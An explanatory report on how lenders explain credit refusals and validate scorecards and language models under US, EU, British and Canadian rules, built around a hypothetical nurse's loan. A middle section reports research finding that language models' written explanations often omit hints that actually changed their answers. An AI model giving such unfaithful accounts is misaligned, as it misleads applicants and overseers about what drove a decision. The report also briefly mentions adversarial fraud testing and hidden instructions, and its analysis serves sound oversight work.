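If a bank refuses someone a loan, it has 30 days to tell the applicant, and American law entitles the applicant to specific reasons. A bank that saves its letters, categories and model versions can reconstruct what its system did. It still has to choose the few facts that mattered most, and more than one choice can be defensible even when every number is on record.

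### Why Congress required reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first banned discrimination only on the basis of sex or marital status. When Congress considered extending it, retirees' groups presented letters from members whom lenders had turned down. Poon describes one from a Mr Brown of Lakewood, New Jersey, who had answered an invitation to apply for a MasterCharge card. He had a retirement income of over $14,000 a year, $50,000 in securities, an apartment he owned outright and almost no debt. The bank rejected him anyway. He concluded that being retired was enough to rule him out, and he wanted his record cleared.

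Another bank told an applicant that its insurance rules did not allow cards for people over 65. This showed the applicant that the bank had no particular doubts about them, and it gave Congress a specific practice to consider banning. Legislators also worried that lenders were using facts with no understandable connection to repayment. Applicants could discover this only if lenders had to name the facts they used. In 1976 Congress extended the Act's ban on discrimination to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to give reasons.

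Montgomery Ward, a large retailer with 26 Fair Isaac scorecards, defended scoring at the hearings. Its credit manager contrasted scoring with "blackballing", the older practice of refusing everyone in a suspect group. Each scorecard used about 12 facts, and no single fact could cause a refusal. He said a low score did not correspond to any particular characteristic of the applicant. But if no single fact causes a refusal, it is unclear which one the lender should give as the reason.

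His argument also didn't rule out discrimination. An official of the Federal Trade Commission described a scorecard at Household Finance that gave white applicants seven points, applicants of Spanish origin four and black applicants none. Race could determine which of two otherwise identical applicants got credit, even though it didn't decide any application by itself. Household replied that the card was an experiment it had dropped in 1970.

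Bill Fair, the co-founder of Fair Isaac, did not testify himself until the late 1970s, at a hearing on lenders who refused people credit cards because of where they lived. According to Poon, the bill under discussion was a response to a reason code that Fair Isaac had written for refusal letters, so the duty to give reasons had exposed a lending practice to legislators as well as to applicants. Fair argued that removing predictive facts would make decisions less accurate, and that lenders should be free to use even race if it helped to predict repayment. He said that if Congress wanted to favour a group, it should openly set a higher acceptance rate for that group, so that everyone could measure it. But Poon points out that a scorecard built on data from discriminatory decisions will repeat the discrimination.

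Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, treats a scoring system as statistically sound only if it is based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied reasonably recently. The lender must also have developed the system to judge creditworthiness, using accepted statistical methods, and must revalidate it periodically. Such a system may give points for age, as long as it doesn't count old age against anyone aged 62 or over. The regulation calls every other system judgmental and restricts its use of age more tightly. A general-purpose language model that recommends approval or refusal would probably be judgmental, because nobody derived its recommendations from a sample of the lender's applicants.

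### From lost points to reason codes

Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and telling applicants only that their score was too low does not comply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now administers the rules for most lenders, and its *Comment for 1002.9* explains how to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each question with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then gives as reasons the questions on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

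Suppose the nurse's bank uses a card with only three questions and declines anyone below 620. (The points are invented.)

| Question | Nurse's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 200 | 210 | 10 | 250 | 50 |
| Credit record | 240 | 210 | none | 245 | 5 |
| Reason for time out of work | 175 | 205 | 30 | 220 | 45 |
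| Total | 615 | 625 | 10 | 715 | 100 |

The applicant's main problem is the reason for her time out of work if the bank compares her with people who just passed, but her time in the job if it compares her with all applicants. Both methods are legal. The first seems more useful to a refused applicant because it shows how she differs from people the bank barely accepted.

The choice of baseline can affect whether she finds a mistake. The language model put her explanation under "left voluntarily", and "lost job" would have earned 40 more points and sent her application to an underwriter. If the letter gives only her time in the job as a reason, she has no reason to question the category. A letter about this three-question card could list both facts. But the CFPB says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so on a card with twelve questions the baseline may determine which facts the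 letter includes.

The letter can also be very brief. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The lender must name a fact that counted heavily, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment.

More complex models don't have separate points for each answer. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes comparing the applicant with an accepted one and dividing the difference in their predicted default risk among their attributes. Suppose the accepted applicant has a 5 percent risk. Giving him the nurse's short time in the job raises it to 7 percent, her employment gap alone raises it to 9 percent, and both together raise it to 15 percent. If the time in the job is changed first, it accounts for 2 points of the increase and the gap for 8. If the gap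 is changed first, it accounts for 4 points and the time in the job for 6. Averaging the two orders attributes 4 points to the time in the job and 6 to the gap.

The calculation is exact, but someone has to choose the reference applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the method provides no basis for that choice. It also warns about treating several related facts as one group. If the group for credit-card use lowers an applicant's score, the cause may be a high balance or a low limit, and she would need to respond differently to each.

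### What a rule trace explains

A rules engine can list the rules it applied and the facts that triggered them. In the earlier example, this rule trace would show how three rules sent the nurse's case to an underwriter because she had been in her job for five months. The trace is a complete account of what the engine did, and anyone can rerun the rules to check it.

But the trace doesn't show why the job rule sets its limit at six months rather than four. Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, made this criticism in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One of his examples was a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug discolours developing teeth, but the rule didn't include that reason. A doctor who saw only the trace therefore couldn't judge when an exception made sense, such as when treating a dangerous infection mattered more than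 avoiding discoloured teeth.

American credit law requires a lender's stated reason for refusing credit to be one that really played a part in the decision. If a bank automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the CFPB requires it to name the bankruptcy, but not to show that the rule is a good one. Scorecards and rules engines can meet this requirement easily, even when their policies are poor.

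### Whether a language model's explanation is true

A language model can write a much fuller explanation than a scorecard or a rules engine can give. For a nurse applying for a loan, it could write that her short time in the job and recent gap in employment make her income uncertain. This sounds like a justification as well as a reason. But the explanation is more text generated by the same model, and it may leave out what actually changed the answer.

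Researchers test whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues steered models towards wrong answers, for example by making "A" the correct choice in every sample question. They reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed the steering, and only one mentioned it.

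In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average, so an explanation's length is not evidence that it is honest.

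Current models may do better, and a hint in an examination question differs from a fact in a loan file. The problem still matters in lending, though. In the 2026 mortgage test by Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, changing only the description of the neighbourhood changed many decisions. A refusal letter that mentioned only income and debt would have hidden that influence.

People also give reasons that weren't the real ones, and an underwriter may misremember why she refused an application. With a language model, the bank can at least repeat the decision. Suppose it runs the nurse's file 20 times and gets 18 refusals. In another 20 runs without the employment gap, it gets 6 refusals, and in 20 with a longer time in the job, it gets 17. The gap clearly mattered, so an explanation that cites only the nurse's time in the job is wrong. This test is better evidence than the model's own account,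 but it covers only the facts that someone thinks to change. Removing a fact can also make the file unusual in a way that itself changes the model's decision.

### Leaving the decision to a scorecard

The bank can avoid much of this difficulty by having the language model extract facts and a scorecard or rules engine make the decision. The nurse's 40 lost points then come from a known category on the scorecard, so the bank can state the reason accurately without knowing how the language model works inside.

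The bank still has to explain the category. "Reason for time out of work" is probably specific enough for the law, but the nurse couldn't tell from it that the bank recorded her as having left voluntarily. The bank should add the category and the sentence from her letter that the model relied on, so that she can reply that her contract had ended. The model might have chosen the category partly because of her name or writing style, and the quoted sentence wouldn't show that, so the bank also needs to test the extraction step for bias.

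This arrangement gives up some of the model's ability to weigh unusual facts together. If the letter contains something important that fits no category, the bank can send the file to an underwriter, but the reasons must then reflect what the underwriter considered. The CFPB says that if an applicant's score falls in the referral band and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's assessment. If the applicant passes the scorecard but fails a later judgmental review, the reasons must come from that review. A bank that lets a language model veto applicants after they pass the scorecard therefore can't use the scorecard's reason codes to explain the refusal.

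### American rules in late 2026

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, first released in September 2023 (CFPB, 2024), it said lenders could not simply tick the nearest item on the checklist in its sample letters if that item didn't describe the real reason.

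The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), removing its explanation of how the law applies to complex models. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and under the official comment, those reasons must still accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that began sending vague letters because of the withdrawal would be taking a considerable legal risk.

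The CFPB made three changes to Regulation B in 2026, none of them to the duty to give reasons, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The most important for scoring removed the "effects test", under which a policy could be illegal if it harmed a protected group without good business reason, even if nobody intended the harm. The changes took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations have sued to stop them. Individual reasons are a weak substitute for the effects test, since each applicant sees one letter and can't tell whether the same reason excludes many more women than men.

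The advocacy group Better Markets has called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Applicants already have a right to reasons, so a new guarantee would help most if it required lenders to prove that the reasons were true. Better Markets also wants independent audits of lending models, which could provide that proof.

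A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The nurse could then find out about "left voluntarily" even if the refusal letter didn't mention it.

### When a score counts as the decision

Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may let a machine alone make an important decision about someone only in certain circumstances, for example when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly agreed. The person can usually then contest the decision. The textbook chapter *Regulatory and Legal Framework* points out that a lender's process therefore has to allow for human review.

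Lenders and credit bureaus could each try to avoid these duties by saying the other was responsible. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the case before the court, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was low.

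The court set no percentage. If a vendor's language model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants and a bank's underwriters agree in 980 cases after a few seconds each, the recommendation probably counts as the decision. If they investigate each file and often disagree, it probably doesn't. The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to others, so when a bank runs the model itself, the more direct question is whether the bank's own decision is fully automated. The nurse's refusal at 615 would be fully automated, since no person saw her file.

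SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a case the court decided in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. The company didn't have to describe every step of the calculation, but handing over the algorithm would not be enough. If it claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh its interests against the customer's.

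This goes further than an American letter that says "length of employment", because the company must tell the customer how it used her data as well as which data it used. The court suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. With a scorecard, the nurse's bank could tell her exactly that under "lost job" she would have scored 655 and an underwriter would have read her file. If a language model had made the whole decision, the bank could only rerun her file with that fact changed and report how often the answer was different.

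## Validation and model risk management

The nurse's bank could explain exactly how it reached her score of 615 and still be using a bad scorecard. Banks use model risk management to find out whether a model is good enough for its job. They keep an inventory of their models, validate and monitor them, and subject them to independent challenge. American bank supervisors developed these practices for statistical models, and in April 2026 they left language models out of their guidance. A bank that uses a language model has to work out for itself which of these practices still apply.

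### From credit scoring to every kind of model

In its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, the OCC told bank managers to understand their scorecards thoroughly, use them only for their intended purpose, validate them regularly, and act when their performance got worse. Its examiners had found staff who weren't trained to monitor a scorecard, and computer systems that couldn't track its results. Some banks had also used scorecards for products, regions or groups of applicants they weren't built for, without checking whether they still worked.

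Broader guidance followed the 2008 financial crisis. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, says institutions had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a crisis, and that independent experts had not questioned those models enough. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on models of every kind, known as SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to list their models, to have someone other than a model's builders validate it, and to review each model at least once a year. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017.

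The supervisors later relaxed some of this for small banks. The OCC (2025) told community banks that it did not require annual validation and would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models, provided the choice was reasonable.

### What counts as a model since April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

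The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 bulletin, so the bulletin's advice to count overrides from the top of the referral band is no longer in force. The OCC's *Retail Lending* booklet, which has its own formulas for override rates, is not on the list of withdrawn documents.

SR 26-2 defines a model more narrowly than SR 11-7 did. SR 11-7 covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. SR 26-2 covers only "complex" methods, drops the word "mathematical", and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as sending a payment. The table applies the new definition to the nurse's bank.

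| Part of the workflow | Covered by SR 26-2? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Yes | It uses statistics to estimate the odds of repayment |
| Minimum age | No | It is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it |
| Cutoff | Arguably | It is a fixed rule, but the bank may have set it from estimates of profit and loss |
| Language model that sorts explanations | No | It is generative AI |
| Decision model that sorts explanations | Probably | It calculates probabilities and writes no text |

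If the bank replaced its language model with a decision model, the guidance would probably cover that step. If it replaced its scorecard with a language model that recommends approval or refusal, the guidance would no longer cover the most important judgment in the workflow. The remaining steps might all be fixed rules, so the whole workflow could fall outside the guidance even though it had become harder to validate.

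The exclusion matters less if the bank keeps its scorecard and feeds the language model's categories into it. The agencies list input quality among the sources of model risk, so anyone who validates the scorecard has to ask how often those categories are wrong. In the footnote, the agencies also tell banks to use their own risk management practices to choose controls for tools the guidance excludes. Stanley (2026) likewise argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still deal with the risks.

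In April the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In mid-September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described generative AI as outside the federal guidance. A request for information only invites comments, so it would not by itself extend the guidance to generative AI.

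### Inventory and materiality

A bank's model inventory lists the models it uses or is developing, with enough information to understand their risks. A scorecard usually needs only one entry. A language model needs an entry for each use, because the same model might copy dates from letters, sort explanations and draft emails to applicants. Each entry should include the exact version, the prompt, the person responsible and the step that uses the answer. The bank can then see which parts of its business would be affected if the vendor changed or withdrew the model.

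Banks also have more trouble tracking language models than scorecards. A bank is unlikely to adopt a scorecard without knowing it, but an underwriter can paste an applicant's letter into a chatbot using a personal account. American Banker therefore asks whether banks can list every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts. A policy against unapproved tools isn't evidence that staff follow it.

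The bank must next decide how much attention each use deserves. Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its exposure (how much its output affects the business) and its purpose. Models used to manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it, and watch for changes that would make it material.

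A bank can estimate how many credit decisions a language model's errors would change without knowing how the model works. Suppose the model sorts applicants' explanations for time out of work into five categories, each worth a set number of points on the bank's scorecard. The bank takes 1,000 past applications that contained such an explanation and scores each one under all five categories. For 850 of them, the category makes no difference to whether the bank approves, refers or declines. If the model puts 5 percent of explanations in the wrong category, and its errors are no more common among the other 150, at most about 8 of the 1,000 applicants get the wrong decision. The bank can reduce that number by making the categories worth fewer points.

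### Conceptual soundness

A validator who examines conceptual soundness asks whether a model's design makes sense. With a scorecard, she can check which loans the builders used, how they defined a bad loan, why they merged certain groups, and whether each answer moves the score in a sensible direction. She can also refit the scorecard on the same data.

She can't do this with a language model the bank rents. The vendor won't normally provide the training data, and even with the model's billions of weights she could not tell why it classifies a summer between contracts as leaving voluntarily. SR 26-2 allows for models whose theory is impractical to evaluate, and suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models instead. These give evidence of how a language model behaves, but no reason to expect the same behaviour on an unfamiliar letter.

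The validator can still examine what the bank designed. She can check whether the five categories overlap, whether the prompt defines them, and what happens to a letter that fits none. If two underwriters read the prompt and disagree about which category fits the nurse's explanation, the bank should rewrite the instruction before testing the model. She can also change only the applicant's name in a letter and check that the category stays the same.

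Comparing a language model with a simpler method may be more useful than comparing it with another language model, which may make the same mistakes. For example, the bank could add a question to its form that applicants answer by ticking one of five boxes. If underwriters investigated 500 cases and found the box correct in 94 percent and the language model correct in 95 percent, the bank would gain very little from the model and would have to manage a vendor, a prompt and the risk of hidden instructions. But applicants may learn which box earns the most points, so the bank has to continue the comparison after changing the form.

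### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened. A lender can compare a scorecard's predicted defaults with the actual number. When a language model assigns a category, there is no later event to compare it with, so someone has to decide what the right category was, and people may disagree.

Suppose two trained employees independently sort 200 explanations and agree on 180, while the model agrees with one of them on 176. If her answers are treated as correct, the model made 24 errors and her colleague made 20. The model agrees with her almost as often as her colleague does, so requiring 98 percent agreement would make no sense. The bank should review the 20 explanations on which the employees differed. If most concern contracts that ended without renewal, the bank needs a clearer definition or a separate category.

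Checking for rare but serious errors requires larger samples. Suppose the bank wants to show that the model invents a fact in fewer than 1 percent of letters. If the true rate were 1 percent, a random sample of 300 letters would contain no such error only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so an error-free sample of that size would be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. An error-free sample of 50 would be poor evidence, because it would occur about 60 percent of the time at a rate of 1 percent.

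Random samples don't test for fraud, because a criminal chooses the wording that works. The bank needs a separate test in which employees try to get a more favorable category from the model.

### Monitoring and revalidation

SR 26-2 describes monitoring as checking whether a model still works as products, clients and markets change. A bank that uses a vendor's language model also has to watch for changes in the model itself.

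When a model gets worse, the bank may adjust it, rebuild it, or apply an overlay, which is a correction to its output. A scorecard that has become too optimistic is easy to correct temporarily, for example by raising the cutoff 20 points. The bank has no equivalent correction when a language model starts confusing two categories, because it doesn't know which answers are wrong. Instead, the bank can send every case in the affected category to a person. If the model sorts 1,000 explanations a week and marks 15 percent "left voluntarily", underwriters would have 150 more files to review each week. At 20 files a day each, that would occupy one and a half underwriters full time.

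Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank needs a model urgently, the agencies allow it to start sooner if it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and adds controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A bank may need this exception regularly for language models, because a vendor can retire a version on 60 days' notice. The bank could let the new version sort a tenth of the explanations at first, with an employee checking each one, and increase the share as the results come in.

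A yearly review is also too infrequent for a component that may change several times a year. SR 26-2 ties the timing of validation partly to how often and how much a model changes, which suggests matching the depth of review to the size of the change. After a small change to the prompt, the bank could rerun its regression set and have someone read the outputs that changed. A new model or a new use would need a fuller review.

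### Effective challenge

Banks have long worried that validation can turn into paperwork. The agencies therefore ask for effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need enough knowledge to find problems, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on what they find.

Suppose a validator finds that the nurse's bank puts most contract workers in the wrong category, but the head of lending wants to launch the product on Monday. Having a validator does not give the bank effective challenge if her bonus depends on the launch or the head of lending can ignore her report. Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but neither prevented disaster, according to American Banker.

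Scorecard validators are usually statisticians, who may not know how contract nurses describe their work. To challenge a language model's categories, a bank needs an experienced underwriter as well as someone who understands prompts and testing. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank is organised. A small bank could therefore ask an underwriter from another branch to look for faults in the system, without setting up a new department.

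Validation can lose its independence if the validator has the language model being tested write the test letters, because those letters may use the phrases that are easiest for the model to classify. Old letters from real applicants are better, along with some that employees write to be hard to classify.

A language model is also harder to get changed than a scorecard. A bank can insist that its own statisticians remove a question from a scorecard, but a large vendor is unlikely to retrain a language model for one customer. Challengers can still change the prompt, restrict what the model's answers can affect, or stop using the model. A bank can judge whether they have this power in practice by counting how often reviews lead to one of these actions. If 40 reviews in a row have led to no changes, the systems may have been excellent, but someone should check that this is the reason.

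### Vendor models

Banks relied on other companies' models long before language models existed, and the agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods private. They still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to check its results over time. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) adds that a bank should document, justify and evaluate any changes it makes to adapt a vendor's model to its needs.

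For a language model, the prompt is the main such change. The validator should be able to ask why each instruction is there and see a test that supports it. If nobody remembers why the prompt includes an instruction to ignore gaps shorter than three months, the bank can run the regression set without it.

A credit-score vendor can show how borrowers at each score repaid, because it built the score to predict repayment. The maker of a general language model has no comparable figures for sorting explanations at this bank. The maker's published test results may help the bank decide which models to try, but they can't replace a test on the bank's own letters. Even a vendor's figures for the right task can mislead, as hospitals found with Epic's first sepsis model.

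A bank that buys a model still carries most of the financial risk. According to American Banker, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, and since 1 January insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If the bank pays $100,000 a year for a model and has to spend $1 million correcting wrongful refusals, it could recover at most $100,000 from the vendor.

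### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), guidance for its examiners on the tools that SR 26-2 leaves out. The title is the current administration's name for all AI, so the guidance covers ordinary language models. The agency prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The OCC starts from the harm a system could do. Examiners may look for tighter controls where a failure would have worse consequences, where the bank has given the system more power to act, and where people supervise it less closely. In the agency's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. SR 26-2 excludes simple rules because of their technique, whereas examiners using the OCC's framework can ask what the rules can do.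 This approach classifies the nurse's workflow better, because a one-line rule there can refuse someone a loan.

The framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. A summary by a law firm, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), describes what examiners may consider under most of them. These would apply to the nurse's bank as follows:

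- **Purpose.** The bank may write down what the model is and isn't for, who can use it, which data it can read, what it can do, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The entry for sorting explanations might forbid using the same output to set interest rates.
- **Risk.** Relevant questions include how serious a wrong decision would be, whether the bank could reverse it, how sensitive the data are and which other systems depend on the answer. A wrong category may cost the nurse a car she needs for work, even if the bank later apologises.
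- **Control.** Besides a human in the loop, the bank may use a human "on the loop", who watches the system with the authority and practical ability to step in. An underwriter with 12 seconds per file could do neither job in any useful sense.
- **Oversight.** Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A model that is right 98 percent of the time could still fail nearly everyone whose letter is in Spanish.
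- **Resilience.** For more consequential uses, the bank may plan and test how to detect a failure, stop the system and carry on without it. The nurse's bank could send all explanations to underwriters for a day to find out whether it has enough of them.
- **Assurance.** The amount of testing and its independence may depend on how material the use is.

When reviewing controls, examiners may also draw on the principles of model risk management. They may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to a system that gives varying answers, changes quickly or depends on a vendor's continuous updates. Much of the older practice would remain, but a fixed annual validation may not suit a language model.

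The OCC's framework does not set requirements. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework, since it contains the questions an examiner may ask.

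The repeated "may" leaves room for inconsistency between examiners. One could accept a monthly sample of 100 explanations, while another could ask for continuous monitoring of the same system. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly, so some of this inconsistency may be resolved with experience.

### State examiners

State supervisors moved earlier. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a resource for examining AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank companies, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the resource as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Unlike SR 26-2, it covers generative AI. By November, states were making AI part of routine examinations, with expectations for how banks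 document its use, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

The playbook could affect more banks than SR 26-2. Pape reports that states supervise about 79 percent of American banks. The conference's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,472 state-supervised banks with $8.38 trillion in assets, an average of about $2.4 billion each, so most are probably far below the $30 billion at which the federal guidance becomes most relevant. Small banks are also the least likely to have specialists in language models, so a list of questions may help them more than principles would.

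Supervisors and state officials disagree about how strict to be. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman*. State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that excluded agentic AI from their guidance, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. These positions conflict when a bank's model decides who gets a loan, but not when it only drafts internal emails.

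### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Other countries have mostly kept language models within their general rules. Since 17 May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The statement's definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, so a system that produces a category such as "left voluntarily" can count as a model, as can one that produces a score. The authority also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions. A workflow that combines rules and a language model would therefore be much harder to exclude from SS1/23 than from SR 26-2.

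Canada's federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, will apply Guideline E-23 to insurers as well as banks from 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. Its approach is also based on risk, so a bank can do less for a minor use.

Unlike supervisory guidance, which aims to keep banks sound, the EU's AI Act is a law that protects applicants. It classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when the AI is used to detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records, and design for human oversight and accuracy. Lenders that use these systems must monitor them, keep logs, and assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. A bank that builds its own scoring system around a vendor's language model may also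 have the provider's duties.

The Act has an exemption for narrow procedural tasks, which might cover a model that only copies a start date from a letter. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so relying on it would be much riskier for a model that sorts the nurse's work history into categories for a credit score. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027, so a lender needs to confirm which date applies to its system.

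### Whether the old framework is enough

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools for making sure AI systems operate safely. This is a good argument, because an examiner can ask what a system is for, who tested it, what happens when it fails and who can stop it, whatever technique the system uses. British and Canadian supervisors have also written one definition that covers both scorecards and AI.

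The opposing view is that SR 11-7 assumed a fixed model with a numerical output. American Banker argues that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful use, so the agencies were right to remove it but should have replaced it. If every change to a prompt needed a six-week validation, a bank that found a mistake affecting contract workers would have to wait six weeks to fix it. Staff might also avoid reporting small changes.

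That is a good argument against rigid procedures but a weaker one against the framework itself, because both the 2025 bulletin and SR 26-2 let a bank fit the work to the risk. The article also predates the OCC's November framework, which supplies part of what the article said was missing.

American Banker's more serious objection concerns agents that work in sequence. Each agent's output becomes the next one's input, and nobody may be responsible for the whole. If five steps are each right 97 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all five will be right in only about 86 percent of cases, even if each step has passed its own validation. SR 26-2 already tells banks to consider how models depend on each other. But a scorecard always passes its score to the same next step, whereas an agent may choose a different sequence for each case, and a validator can't test every possible sequence.

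The objection is much weaker for an LLM component that performs one bounded step. The nurse's bank knows which five answers the model can give and what the scorecard will do with each. It can test the step alone and then run complete applications through the workflow, as it would with any other model. However, it cannot establish from the model's design why an answer should be right, so the validator must rely more on testing than she did with a scorecard.
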